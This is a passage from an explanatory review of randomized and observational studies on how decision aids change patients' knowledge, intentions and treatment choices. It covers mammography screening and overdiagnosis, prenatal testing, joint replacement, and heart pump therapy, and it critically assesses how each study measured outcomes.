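| Informed choice, counting only conceptual knowledge | 50% | 19% |

The difference in intentions has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 19 percentage points, so the extra pages almost certainly changed some women's minds. Few of them seem to have turned against screening. According to *Impact of informed decision making on breast cancer screening* in The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, 16% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis were unsure whether they would go and 10% thought it unlikely, compared with 7% and 6% of the others. The larger share of unsure women therefore accounts for about two thirds of the fall in intentions. The interviewers did not ask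 about intentions before the women read the booklets, so these figures give only the net shift.

### How the trial scored an informed choice

The trial's main outcome was informed choice, which combines knowledge, attitude and intention. Pérez-Lacasta and colleagues, who adopted the measure for a trial in Spain, describe the scoring. Their knowledge test has 22 marks, half for concepts (such as whether every breast cancer causes illness) and half for numbers (such as how many deaths screening prevents). To pass, a woman needs at least half the marks on each of three topics (deaths prevented, false positives and overdiagnosis), including at least one mark for a number on each. She also rates screening on five scales, for example as beneficial or worthwhile, and a total of 20 or more out of 25 counts as a positive attitude. Finally, she says whether she will have a mammogram, and only "definitely"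 and "likely" count as intending to.

Under these rules, a woman who understood overdiagnosis perfectly but couldn't remember any figures three weeks later would fail. When Hersch and colleagues rescored the same answers on conceptual knowledge alone, the gap between the groups grew from 9 points to 30.

Numbers can matter, since a woman who would accept one case of overdiagnosis for each life saved might not accept ten. But she could have weighed the figures when she read the booklet and forgotten them since, and the stricter test would then count her choice as uninformed. The conceptual version seems a fairer test of whether she knew the main facts when she chose, though it can't show that she had a realistic idea of the odds.

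With either threshold, the composite is a poor guide to preferences. Among women who passed the full knowledge test, roughly 81% of those who had read about overdiagnosis and 89% of the others had an intention that fit their attitude. (Both shares may be slightly low, because a few women skipped attitude questions.) All of the improvement in informed choice therefore came from the knowledge test. The scoring also credits some women with a choice they haven't made. For example, a woman who passes the test, scores 19 for attitude and says she is unsure counts as having made an informed choice against screening.

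### What carried the effect

The booklets differed in one body of fact, but the extra pages about unnecessary cancer treatment could have changed the women's minds by frightening them as well as by informing them. In *How information about overdetection changes breast cancer screening decisions*, Hersch, McGeechan and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations with a mediation analysis of 811 women from the trial.

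Mediation analysis divides an effect among the routes by which it might have traveled. In the simplest case there is one intermediate step, or mediator, such as knowledge. Researchers estimate how much the booklet changes knowledge (*a*), and then how much intentions differ between women who read the same booklet but differ by one point in knowledge (*b*). The product *ab* is the indirect effect, and whatever remains is the direct effect, *c*′:

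total effect = *c*′ + *ab*

In a serial analysis, one mediator can influence the next. Suppose the booklet raised knowledge by two points, each point of knowledge lowered the attitude score by half a point, and each point of attitude raised the intention score by 0.1. The route from booklet to knowledge to attitude to intention would then change intention by 2 × (−0.5) × 0.1 = −0.1. Hersch and colleagues tested four mediators: knowledge of overdiagnosis, worry about breast cancer, attitude to screening, and anticipated regret (how much a woman expects to regret her choice). If each mediator can influence all the later ones, there are 15 indirect routes from the booklet to intention.

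The booklet worked in several ways, but its effects on knowledge and attitudes were particularly important. It greatly improved women's understanding of overdiagnosis, which in turn changed their attitudes. Another reason to doubt that fear of cancer explains the effect is that women who had read about overdiagnosis worried less about breast cancer than the other group, although by 12 months the difference could have been chance (Hersch, Jansen and colleagues, 2016, *Overdetection information in a breast cancer screening decision aid*).

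The analysis is weaker evidence than the trial itself. Randomization ensures that the booklet caused the differences in knowledge, worry and so on, but not that knowledge caused the differences in attitude. Women who understood the material may have been more skeptical of medicine to begin with. The link from attitude to intention is also close to guaranteed, since a woman who has just called screening worthwhile will usually say she intends to have it.

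The booklet also changed attitudes directly, apart from its effect on measured knowledge. Women may have learned things that the test did not cover. The booklet's tone and emphasis may also have influenced them, which the trial's critics suspected.

### Whether the booklet misled women

In *Informed Decision-Making and Breast Cancer Screening*, Sasieni, Smith and Duffy (2015) argued, among other objections, that the results were largely tautological, because women who read about overdiagnosis will be better at repeating what they read. This is a fair criticism of the knowledge score, since the control group took a test on a topic its booklet had left out. It doesn't affect the results for attitudes and intentions, because those questions had no correct answer.

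They also thought the booklet gave a distorted picture. It did not mention that independent experts had judged screening worthwhile and that the health service was following their advice. It used icons of the same size for a death, an overdiagnosis and a false positive, as if all three mattered equally. It described the side effects of chemotherapy without making clear that doctors mostly use it for advanced cancers. Its figure for overdiagnosis looked too high because it seemed to cover only the 20 years of screening. If so, some of the extra cancers would have been found later anyway.

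Several of these complaints can't explain the difference between the groups. Neither booklet mentioned the experts' advice, and both gave the same figure for deaths prevented, so any faults there would have affected both groups. The booklets differed only in that one included the overdiagnosis figure, its icons and the account of unnecessary treatment. If that figure was too high, some women changed their preference because of an error, and their new preference deserves little more weight than the old one. An earlier study, *Women's views on overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, concluded that the effect on intentions may depend heavily on the rate of overdiagnosis, so the size of the error would matter.

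Sasieni and colleagues' objection to the booklet's estimate of deaths prevented is weaker. They argued that its figure of four in 1,000 applied to women invited to screening, and that the figure for women who attend should be about six in 1,000. But the ASCO Post reports that the researchers had adjusted their estimates to reflect regular screening. The booklet's other figures are consistent with this. It gave the risk of dying of breast cancer without screening as 12 in 1,000, so preventing four deaths would be a reduction of a third, well above the 20% that Pérez-Lacasta and colleagues cite for screening in general.

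The icons are harder to judge. The critics would have preferred icons scaled to quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. This would show that a death matters more than a false alarm, but it would also build in an average person's weights, and a decision aid is meant to let each woman apply her own. Their complaint about the missing recommendation seems stronger, because an expert panel's judgment is also evidence and many women in the earlier study wanted encouragement to have screening.

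Of the women who received the booklet that covered overdiagnosis, 36% thought it was slanted against screening and 20% thought it was slanted in favor. These ratings don't prove bias, because people who have heard for years that screening saves lives may find any account of its harms slanted. In the same group, 25% strongly agreed that the booklet helped them decide, compared with 38% of the control group. The critics were most troubled by the rise in uncertainty. But a woman who was sure only because she had never heard of a harm is not obviously worse off for having doubts, though ideally an aid would help her resolve them.

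The dispute continued in the same journal in 2016, with a letter from the trial's researchers and then a *Response to Hersch et al* (2016). When others later criticized a related study, Hersch, Copp and colleagues (2020), in *Authors' response*, agreed that overdiagnosis is difficult to quantify and said this was why they had shown women a wide range of published estimates. Doing the same in the trial would have shown how much the women's intentions depended on the disputed figure.

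### Two years later

Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Women About Overdetection in Breast Cancer Screening*, reached 712 of the women after two years. Those who had read about overdiagnosis were still more likely to have adequate conceptual knowledge (34.4% against 20.1% of the control group). The two groups had differed by 13 percentage points in their intention to be screened, but similar proportions reported having had a mammogram, at 55.1% of those who had read about overdiagnosis and 56.0% of the control group.

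One explanation is that the change of mind wore off. Hersch, Barratt and colleagues (2017), in *Informing women about overdetection in breast cancer screening*, give the figures as odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference between the groups:

| | Soon after the booklet | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate conceptual knowledge | 5.53 | 2.04 |
| Positive attitude to screening | 0.42 | 0.89 |
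| Intends to have screening | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Knowledge faded but remained clearly better, while the differences in attitudes and intentions shrank enough that they could have been due to chance. The German trial by Reder and Kolip also showed signs of fading, as the share of the aid group who had made an informed choice fell from 62% just after the aid to 40% three months later.

However, fading alone doesn't explain the timing. In the first six months, 15% of the women who had read about overdiagnosis had a mammogram, compared with 20% of the control group. By 12 months the figure was 29% in both groups, as Hersch and colleagues report, yet attitudes still differed. If the six-month gap was real, the women who had read about overdiagnosis caught up while their group was still less keen on screening. But the gap narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may have been due to chance.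 Having a mammogram could also have made women think better of screening.

Reminders and advice may have helped them catch up. The women were approaching the age at which the Australian program starts inviting women, so many would have received an official letter during the follow-up. In *Response to Kraut*, Hersch, Barratt and McCaffery point out that the booklets came by post and that the trial included no consultation with a doctor. They were answering a Canadian family doctor who had seen screening fall among her low-risk patients after she discussed the benefits and harms with them. Talking with a doctor can evidently raise or lower screening, and Hersch and colleagues call for trials of such discussions.

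The intentions may also have been weak from the start. In the control group, which was not told about overdiagnosis, 87% said they would have a mammogram in the next two to three years, but only 56% had one within two years. Some of the remaining women may have had one in the third year.

If many women don't act on their intentions, a large change in intentions should produce only a small change in attendance. Suppose that 50% of women who say they are likely to attend screening do so within two years, along with 30% of those who are unsure and 10% of those who say they are unlikely to. Out of every 100 women, the booklet moved about nine from likely to unsure and four from likely to unlikely. Attendance would then fall by 9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.4, or 3.4 percentage points. The trial was too small to detect this, since its confidence interval includes a drop of about eight points.

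A much larger French trial, *Decision aid on breast cancer screening reduces attendance rate*, did find a small drop. Researchers sent women the usual screening invitation either alone or with a decision aid. Among nearly 16,000 women, 40.3% of those who received the aid attended, compared with 42.1% of the others. Some women in the Australian trial who read about overdiagnosis may also have stayed away because of it, but too few for the trial to detect.

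The last explanation is that women reconsidered and decided that they wanted screening. In *Reflections on overdetection*, Hersch, Jansen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 50 women from across the trial's two groups at length after two to three months. They interviewed 45 of them again at one year and 38 at two years. Some women found the news about overdiagnosis upsetting and began to doubt that screening was worthwhile, but it did not trouble others. By the end, many wanted screening. They still accepted that overdiagnosis was a risk, but other things mattered more to them.

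The interviews are the trial's most direct evidence about endorsement, and they support the preference that most women probably held before they read anything. If a woman returns to her first choice because she has forgotten a fact, that isn't evidence of what an informed person wants. But these women remembered the fact and gave it less weight than they had at first. However, invitations, doctors and friends had influenced them in the meantime, and three long interviews about overdiagnosis will make anyone reflect more than usual. The interviews suggest that the women reconsidered, but they can't show how much of the convergence this explains.

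Several of these causes probably operated together. Doubtful women put off screening, an invitation or a doctor prompted some of them to go, and others came to accept the risk. The few who stayed away permanently would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

### Spain and Italy

In Spain, facts about overdiagnosis did not change women's intentions to be screened, even at first. Pérez-Lacasta and colleagues ran the InforMa trial with 400 women aged 49 or 50 who were about to receive their first screening invitation. The researchers randomized 40 health districts. Women in half of them received a decision aid with detailed figures on benefits and harms, and the rest received the standard leaflet, which recommended screening and mentioned no harms.

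The aid raised informed choice from 0.5% (one woman) to 23.2%. It also taught women about overdiagnosis. In the aid group, 58% knew that some women get treatment they do not need, compared with 20% of the leaflet group. Yet the groups had similar attitudes, and 82.8% of the aid group and 82.2% of the leaflet group intended to have screening. 63.1% and 65.5%, respectively, attended.

The women's reported values may explain why. In the aid group, 83% rated avoiding death from breast cancer as very important to their decision, while 47% rated overdiagnosis as very important. The leaflet group gave nearly the same answers. If most women weigh the two outcomes this way, learning about overdiagnosis will make screening less appealing to them, but they will still prefer it to not being screened.

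That does not explain the contrast with Australia, where similar information changed the intentions of 13 women in 100. About four in five of the Spanish women had already had a mammogram, and perhaps had a habit of screening, whereas none of the Australian women had had one in the past two years. The Spanish aid also gave figures on deaths prevented, which the leaflet lacked, and these may have offset the information about harms. The Australian trial gave both groups the same information about benefits, so it is the better test of the effect of information about overdiagnosis alone.

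In the Spanish aid group, 53% of the 47 women who had made an informed choice attended screening, compared with 66% of the rest. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance with so few women, and women who master such material may differ from the others in ways that also affect attendance. The gap therefore does not establish that understanding the facts makes women less likely to attend.

In *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, Roberto, Colombo and colleagues (2020) compared a 19-screen online aid with an online brochure in a larger trial across six Italian screening programs. The aid modestly increased informed choice (43.9% against 36.9%), and more women who received it knew what overdiagnosis was (38.3% against 25.2%). Attendance was 84% with the aid and 83% with the brochure.

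These figures are weak evidence of how women respond to overdiagnosis, because the two groups saw such similar information. The brochure also gave figures for overdiagnosis, and women who used the aid visited fewer than five pages on average. About 98% of both groups intended to be screened, which left almost no room for a difference in intentions. Only 1,001 of the 2,119 women who entered the trial finished it, with more dropping out of the aid group, and people who complete a questionnaire about screening probably favour it. The rates of informed choice are not comparable with the Spanish ones, because Italian women needed nine correct answers out of 13 and did not have to pass each topic separately.

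In both countries the information may have come too late. *Danish Women Make Decisions about Participation in Breast Cancer Screening* (2024), a survey by Røssell, Bekker and colleagues, found that women decide whether to have screening before they receive the information that comes with the invitation. Changing a woman's mind with a booklet is probably harder than influencing a decision she hasn't made yet.

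### Women who declined

Some women do act on what they have learned about overdiagnosis, though this can't be seen in an average. For *Decisions to decline breast screening and/or breast cancer treatment*, Jeffers, Pilnick and Armstrong (2024) interviewed 20 women aged 49 to 76 whom the British screening program had invited. Each had turned down a mammogram, a follow-up test such as a biopsy, or cancer treatment because of concerns about overdiagnosis or overtreatment.

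These women refused what the health service offered, which goes further than telling an interviewer that one is unsure. Some refused after doctors had found something suspicious, when refusing is presumably much harder. They were also willing to explain their reasons to a researcher, which suggests that they still stood by them. So a preference against screening can persist after an official invitation, and for some people it is settled.

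The sample cannot show how common such women are. The researchers recruited through social media, online forums and word of mouth, which tend to reach women with strong opinions, and women who regretted declining screening would have had less reason to volunteer. The researchers also did not randomly assign information, so some women may have distrusted screening before they found the argument about overdiagnosis.

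## Prenatal tests and joint replacement: what informed patients went on to do

The Australian women who read about overdiagnosis became less interested in screening but had mammograms about as often as the others. Researchers studying prenatal tests and joint replacement often take their main results from medical records, so they can report what patients did and not only what they planned. But records are an imperfect measure of what patients want, because the treatment a patient receives depends partly on what the doctor offers.

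### A guide to prenatal testing

Prenatal screening uses blood samples and ultrasound to estimate the chance that a fetus has Down syndrome or another condition caused by an abnormal number of chromosomes. A definite answer requires an invasive test, either amniocentesis, which takes some of the fluid around the fetus, or chorionic villus sampling, which takes a small piece of the placenta. Either test occasionally causes a miscarriage, and whether the answer is worth that risk depends on what the woman would do with it.

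Kuppermann, Pena and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Enhanced Information, Values Clarification, and Removal of Financial Barriers*, studied which prenatal tests women choose when they know their options and don't have to pay. They recruited women in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not yet had any prenatal tests in their pregnancy. Nearly half had no education beyond high school. The researchers randomly assigned 357 of the 710 women in the analysis to use a computer guide, and paid for any test in the guide that a woman's insurance did not cover. The other 353 had usual care and no help with the cost.

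The guide takes 45 to 60 minutes. An actress explains the tests and their accuracy, describes Down syndrome over a lifetime, and says it is reasonable to have no test, start with screening, or go straight to an invasive test. The user then sees how likely a fetus is to be affected at her age. Finally, she answers questions about her values, and the program highlights the strategy that best fits her answers.

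| | Guide and free tests | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any invasive test | 5.9% | 12.3% |
| No testing | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| Screening only | 68.5% | 67.3% |
| Screening, then an invasive test | 2.9% | 7.7% |
| Straight to an invasive test | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Average knowledge score (out of 15) | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Correct about the risk of miscarriage | 73.8% | 59.0% |
| Correct about the chance of Down syndrome | 58.7% | 46.1% |
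| Decisional conflict (out of 100) | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Decision regret (out of 100) | 8.3 | 6.8 |

Invasive testing was about half as common in the guide group as in the control group, even though it was free for women in the guide group. Most of the difference came from women who had screening first. Perhaps a worrying screening result led some women in the control group to have a procedure that better informed women declined.

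The rise in women who had no test at all is less certain. Their share rose by only about five percentage points, which could be chance. Kuppermann and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.30, but that ratio compares women who had no test with women who had screening followed by an invasive test. It is large mainly because the second group shrank, so it does not mean that refusals tripled.

The researchers measured knowledge by telephone at 24 to 36 weeks of pregnancy, well after most women would have decided, so the gap in knowledge may have been wider when they decided. Wong, Asim and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, pooled trials of similar aids and found a gain in knowledge of 0.77 standard deviations when researchers tested women immediately, but only 0.15 when they tested later.

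Decisional conflict and regret were low in both groups, and the differences could be due to chance. The regret scores are hard to interpret because the interviews took place before the births, when a woman who had declined testing did not yet know whether her baby had a chromosomal condition. The researchers knew of five affected pregnancies, all found through testing, so the trial can't show whether a woman who skipped the tests and then had an affected child would regret her choice.

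It is also unclear whether the guide helped women choose in line with their values. Of the eight trials that Wong and colleagues reviewed, only one measured this. In that trial, nearly all women's choices fit their values, both with the aid (94.2%) and without it (92.7%).

### Why the trial can't show which part worked

Women in the guide group received facts, a values exercise and free tests, so the trial measures only the combined effect of all three, though some of them are more likely than others to explain it.

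Free tests probably didn't cause the fall. People usually want more of something when it costs less, so if free tests had any effect on invasive testing, they probably increased it. If they did increase it, the guide lowered invasive testing by more than the trial shows.

The suggestions that came out of the values exercise don't seem to explain the fall either. Among the 309 women who finished the program and whose suggestion the researchers could see, it suggested going straight to an invasive test to 9.7%, or about 30 women. That is twice the share of the control group who did so. But only 11 women in the whole guide group went straight to an invasive test, so most of the 30 apparently did something else. (Answering the questions may still have changed some women's minds, whatever the program then suggested.)

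Kuppermann and colleagues report that 75% of women followed the suggested strategy, but about 56% would have matched it by chance. The program suggested starting with screening to 72% of women, and most women start with screening anyway.

That leaves the facts, but these included more than the odds. The guide also made clear that a woman may decline all testing. Clinicians often simply recommend screening, and a woman who has never heard that refusing is reasonable may agree to it as routine. In an article by Contie for the US National Institutes of Health, Kuppermann said that at least some women had undergone tests without being clear about the implications.

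Mistaken beliefs about the risk of miscarriage could also have mattered, but the researchers counted overestimates and underestimates alike as wrong and did not report them separately. Learning the actual risk may lead a woman who thought amniocentesis was completely safe to turn it down, but may make one who thought it often ends a pregnancy willing to have it.

The researchers also chose not to ask about knowledge and attitudes before women decided, because the questions might have influenced the decision. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant they could not trace how the guide worked.

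A factorial trial could separate the effects of the facts, the values exercise and the free tests. Researchers would decide at random, and independently, whether each woman received each of the three, which makes eight possible combinations. They could then estimate the effect of free tests, for example, by comparing all the women who received them with all those who didn't, since the two groups would otherwise be alike.

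### Fewer joint replacements at Group Health

Hip or knee replacement relieves pain for many people with arthritis, but exercise, weight loss and drugs can too. In 2009 Group Health, a Seattle cooperative that provided insurance and care, began giving video decision aids to patients considering surgery. Group Health's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012) describes a study led by David Arterburn, a physician there, of 9,515 patients. After Group Health introduced the videos, patients had 26% fewer hip replacements and 38% fewer knee replacements over six months.

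The videos could plausibly have had such an effect. Charles Jung, the head of orthopedics, said patients often had wishful ideas about surgery, and mentioned one who expected to be his club's singles tennis champion again. The videos explained that recovery takes three months, that an artificial joint lasts 10 to 20 years, and that some patients get an infection or need another operation.

Arterburn and his colleagues compared patients who saw an orthopedic provider between January 2009 and July 2010 with patients who saw one between January 2007 and July 2008, according to the Commonwealth Fund, which paid for the study. They adjusted for age, severity and other differences, but they did not randomize patients, so the effects of other changes between the two periods could be mistaken for effects of the videos. Group Health acknowledges that it was also reorganizing primary care, which may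 have affected the rate of surgery. There was also a recession in the United States, which may have led some people to put off operations.

The program involved more than showing videos to patients. *Surgeons decrease joint replacement rates, costs*, a trade-press article, reports that clinic staff also had to watch the videos, and that managers visited each clinic and monitored how it used them. A surgeon who has watched a balanced video about surgery and its alternatives may recommend surgery less often, even to patients who never see the video.

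Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, reports that only 41% of eligible hip patients and 28% of eligible knee patients received a video. Knee replacements fell by 38%. If the knee patients who received a video would otherwise have had surgery as often as the rest, replacements would have fallen by only 28% even if all of them had refused surgery.

Surgeons gave the videos mostly to the best candidates for surgery, who would otherwise have had more than their share of the operations. The videos could therefore explain the whole fall, but only if they were remarkably persuasive. If recipients would otherwise have had 60% of the knee operations, for example, the videos would have had to prevent nearly two thirds of those.

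The trade-press article concludes that staff training was responsible, because the fall tended to occur among patients who did not receive a video. That doesn't quite follow. Some surgeons withheld the videos from patients who were a long way from needing surgery, so the patients without a video in the second period included many who were unlikely to have an operation anyway. Their rate would have looked low even if the training had done nothing. (The Commonwealth Fund's summary makes the opposite mistake and presents the 26% and 38% as differences among patients who received the aids, when the study compared all eligible patients.)

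Six months is also a short time to follow patients with arthritis, and Group Health concedes that those who decided against surgery may have had it later. A delay can still be worthwhile, since a person who gets an artificial joint at 70 is less likely to outlive it than one who gets it at 60. But postponing surgery is a much smaller change of mind than refusing it.

### Delay or avoidance

Randomized trials avoid the problem of comparing two different periods, and they have found smaller effects in joint replacement. *Impact of patient decision aids on appropriate and timely access* (2016) reports a Canadian trial that randomized 343 patients with hip or knee arthritis. Both groups received the usual education, and one group also received a decision aid and a report for the surgeon on each patient's preferences. Surgery rates were 73.2% in that group and 80.5% in the control group, a difference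 that could be due to chance.

Trenaman, Stacey and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term effect of patient decision aids on use of joint replacement*, followed 324 of these patients for up to seven years through administrative records. After two years, 119 of the 161 patients in the aid group (73.9%) and 129 of the 163 in the control group (79.1%) had had surgery. Over the next five years, 17 more patients in each group had it, bringing the totals to about 84% and 90%.

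The share of patients who had undergone surgery was about five percentage points lower in the aid group at two years, and still about five points lower at seven. If the aid had only delayed surgery, that gap should have closed. So if the aid had an effect, it led a small number of patients to avoid surgery for years. But the trial can't establish that there was any effect, since its results are compatible with anything from a 27% lower to a 17% higher rate of surgery.

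The Danish arthritis trial, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, points more toward delayed surgery, because the gap in surgery between its groups more than halved within six months. The Canadian patients may also have delayed surgery in the months before the two-year count.

Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact Of Decision Aids On Adults Considering Hip Or Knee Surgery*, cite another randomized trial that found no significant difference in how many patients chose surgery. For their own study in ten American health systems, they matched patients who had used a decision aid with similar patients who hadn't. In the reverse of Group Health's result, the patients who had used an aid were more likely to have surgery within six months. Their odds of surgery were 2.6 times as high among hip patients and 1.8 times as high among knee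 patients.

The aids probably didn't cause this increase. Practices may have chosen patients for the aid because they were good candidates for surgery, and the researchers could not match patients on how long they had lived with arthritis. Hurley and colleagues write that such selection would bias their results toward finding no effect, but that is true only if the aids reduce surgery. Otherwise, selection would create a false increase or exaggerate a real one.

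A firm called Health Dialog had helped produce the videos in both studies, yet surgery was much less common with the aids in one study and much more common with them in the other. Something other than the content must therefore explain most of the difference. Possible explanations include how patients were selected and how doctors were paid. Group Health's doctors earned a salary with no bonus for extra procedures, whereas many practices in the other study earned a fee for each operation.

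### An aid that increased surgery

In the United States, Black patients with arthritis of the knee are less likely than white patients to have a knee replacement and less willing to have one. *Disparities across Diverse Populations in the Health and Treatment of Patients*, a review, describes a study in which the odds of being willing were 57% lower for Black patients after adjustment for symptoms, income, insurance and other factors. Black patients who understood the procedure better were more willing to have it. Black patients may also have had fewer chances than white patients to learn about it informally. In a survey included in *Racial Differences in Utilization of and Factors Contributing to the Use*, another review, they were less likely to have a friend or relative with an artificial knee.

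If a lack of information is part of the reason, an aid should increase surgery in this group. Ibrahim, Blum and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of a Decision Aid on Access to Total Knee Replacement* with 336 Black patients aged 50 or over with chronic knee pain. They randomly assigned patients to watch a 40-minute video on treatments for knee arthritis, including surgery, or to receive a booklet on living with the disease. Within a year, 14.8% of the video group had a knee replacement, compared with 7.7% of the booklet group.

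Surgery nearly doubled, but the numbers are small. If the groups were about the same size, the difference is roughly 12 operations.

The booklet did not mention joint replacement, so the trial compared people who had just heard about the operation with people who had not. That differs from testing the effect of correcting a false belief about it. Some patients may only have needed a reminder to ask.

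The video tended to have a larger effect on patients who, when asked at the start, said they would have surgery if their surgeon recommended it, which supports this reading. If the video had worked mainly by overcoming unfounded fears, one might expect a larger effect on the unwilling. But differences between subgroups of a small trial are unreliable, and unwilling patients may have been too far from their break-even point for one video to change their minds.

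### Whether facts favor less treatment

The Philadelphia trial shows that decision aids don't always reduce treatment. Many researchers expect them to, and Hurley and colleagues cite a review of 15 trials in which aids made patients more likely to choose less invasive options, although only five of the trials had significant results. The facts in an aid may correct patients' errors in either direction, making surgery less attractive to Jung's tennis player and more attractive to a patient who has heard only bad things about it, or nothing at all.

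The same results would also appear if aids moved people toward whatever their usual information leaves out. A patient who sees an orthopedic surgeon already knows that surgery might help, so an aid mostly adds information about its risks and the alternatives. The Philadelphia booklet left out surgery, so the video added it. The two explanations overlap, because people are often mistaken about things that nobody has told them. But they affect how much weight the new preference deserves. A preference based on a corrected belief is better founded than the old one, while a preference that changed because someone drew attention to one option might change back when someone draws attention to another.

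To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask each patient, before and after the aid, how likely they think surgery is to succeed and whether they want it. If the aid changes preferences by correcting expectations, patients who were too optimistic should turn away from surgery and those who were too pessimistic should turn toward it, even in a single trial of one aid. Both groups should move in the same direction if attention explains the change. None of the joint replacement studies described here reported such a comparison.

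### The clinician's part

Doctors can influence treatment by shaping what patients want and by deciding what to offer them. The Danish trial suggests how much the offer can matter. In the control group, surgeons scheduled joint replacement for more patients than said they preferred it. In the aid group, whose surgeons had three hours of training in shared decisions, the number scheduled at first matched the number who preferred surgery, but more of these patients went on to have it. Overall, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to get the treatment they preferred.

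A patient's preference can also influence what the doctor recommends. *Racial Differences in Utilization of and Factors Contributing to the Use* reports that, among 457 American veterans with knee arthritis, the odds that a surgeon recommended joint replacement were about half as high for Black patients as for white patients before adjustment for preferences. In the same study, 68% of white patients had said they were definitely willing to consider the operation, compared with 49% of Black patients. Once the researchers took this into account, the remaining difference in recommendations could have been due to chance. If surgeons respond to how willing a patient seems, patients who are reluctant because they lack information can be offered surgery less often, and they may never learn that a better informed answer would have led to a different recommendation.

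Latenstein, Thunnissen and colleagues (2020), in *The association between patients' preferred treatment*, followed preferences to the treatment itself. They studied 1,152 patients at a Dutch hospital who had gallstones or a hernia in the groin. Guidelines allow some patients with mild symptoms to wait and see instead of having surgery. Patients saw a surgeon, used an online aid that asked which treatment they preferred, and returned after a week or two to decide. The counts for the two conditions together are:

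| Preference after the aid | Waited | Had surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 154 | 44 |
| Unsure | 66 | 69 |
| Surgery | 99 | 720 |

Of the patients who had a preference, 86% received the treatment they preferred. Preference matched treatment much more closely than intention matched attendance in the Australian mammography trial, perhaps because these patients were already in pain and had an appointment to decide on treatment.

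Patients who preferred to wait were less likely to get the treatment they wanted (77.8%) than those who preferred surgery (87.9%). Surgeons' eagerness to operate seems an unlikely explanation, because 99 patients who wanted surgery didn't have it, while only 44 who preferred to wait had surgery. Patients who preferred to wait were also less certain of their preference. And that preference is easier to overturn, because patients who wait can still have surgery after the next bad attack, while those who have had surgery can't go back to waiting.

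The study had no control group, and Latenstein and colleagues did not know what patients had wanted before using the aid. The patients had also already talked to a surgeon, so some of the agreement between preference and treatment may have arisen because patients adopted the surgeon's view before anyone recorded their own.

In *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026) recorded the doctor's view separately. Their patients had pancreatic cancer that had spread, which doctors can slow but not cure. The main options were an intensive chemotherapy called FOLFIRINOX, another chemotherapy called NABGEM, and supportive care, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer. After a first consultation, most patients took a few days to think and use an online aid at home.

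In 59 cases, the researchers knew both the patient's preference after using the aid and the oncologist's preference after the first consultation. The two differed in 22 of these cases (37%). In a survey at the start, only 3% of clinicians thought the aid would lead patients' preferences to differ from their doctor's more often.

| Patient's preference | Patients | Oncologist preferred something else | Patients with this preference who received it |
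|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX | 27 | 7% | 91% |
| NABGEM | 22 | 50% | 57% |
| Supportive care | 10 | 90% | 44% |

Patients and doctors agreed on intensive treatment and disagreed most when the patient wanted none. The last row covers only ten people, and the way patients entered the study explains part of the disagreement. Doctors were unlikely to offer the aid to someone for whom supportive care was clearly right, so nearly everyone in the study had an oncologist who thought chemotherapy was worth considering. Patients who wanted supportive care were therefore bound to disagree with their oncologists in most cases. Some oncologists may also have named the treatment they would advise if the patient wanted treatment, without actually advising it.

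The 37% also doesn't show that the aid changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not ask patients beforehand what they wanted. Some may have leaned toward supportive care as soon as they heard the diagnosis.

The treatment that patients finally received is harder to explain away. Everyone whose clinician preferred supportive care received it, but fewer than half of the patients who preferred it themselves did. Part of this difference is medical, since clinicians favored supportive care mostly for patients they expected to die within three months, who may have been too ill for anything else. The rest could be because oncologists pressured patients, or because patients learned something in a second consultation and willingly changed their minds. Graus and colleagues can't tell which, but they could have found out by asking patients again, just before treatment began, which option they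 wanted and why.

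## Heart pumps: whether choices match patients' values

Values-choice concordance measures whether a patient's choice matches what they care about. It is meant to catch mismatches that can be missed by comparing treatment with stated preference, as the studies of gallstones and pancreatic cancer did. For example, someone with severe heart failure might agree to major surgery because the doctors seem to expect it, although they most want to spend their remaining time at home. If this patient had the surgery, the earlier studies' method would count it as a match.

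A left ventricular assist device, or LVAD, is a mechanical pump that surgeons attach to a failing heart. Some patients have one while they wait for a transplant. For those who can't have a transplant, the pump is permanent, and doctors call it destination therapy. It may prolong life, but it requires major surgery, and complications such as strokes, bleeding and infection are common. The pump is powered through a cable that passes through the skin, so the patient must always be connected to batteries or a wall socket. Most patients also need a caregiver. A patient who declines the pump continues with drugs and will probably die sooner, but avoids the surgery and the burdens of living with the device.

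### The DECIDE-LVAD trial

Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, tested a decision aid for this choice at six American hospitals. The aid was a 26-minute video and an eight-page pamphlet, and staff had two and a half hours of training in using it. Because the training could influence how staff treated every patient, the researchers randomized the order in which hospitals adopted the aid instead of randomizing individual patients. In this stepped-wedge design, all six hospitals began with their existing materials, often pamphlets and videos from the pump industry, and switched to the aid at different times. Of the 248 patients who enrolled, 135 did so before their hospital switched and 113 afterwards.

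The researchers measured values with a single question, which asked patients to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 10. A 1 meant doing everything possible to live longer, even if that meant major surgery and reliance on a machine. A 10 meant accepting the time they had left and avoiding both. Earlier interviews had suggested that this value mattered more than any other in the decision.

| | Usual education | Decision aid |
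|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before education | 59.5% | 59.1% |
| Knowledge just after education | 64.9% | 70.0% |
| Knowledge at one month | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Values score before education | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Values score at one month | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Said at one month that they wanted the pump | 92% | 61% |
| Concordance of values with reported choice | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Concordance of values with treatment received | 0.27 | 0.26 |
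| Received a pump by six months | 83% | 52% |
| Decisional conflict at one month (out of 100) | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Decision regret at six months (out of 100) | 12.1 | 19.1 |

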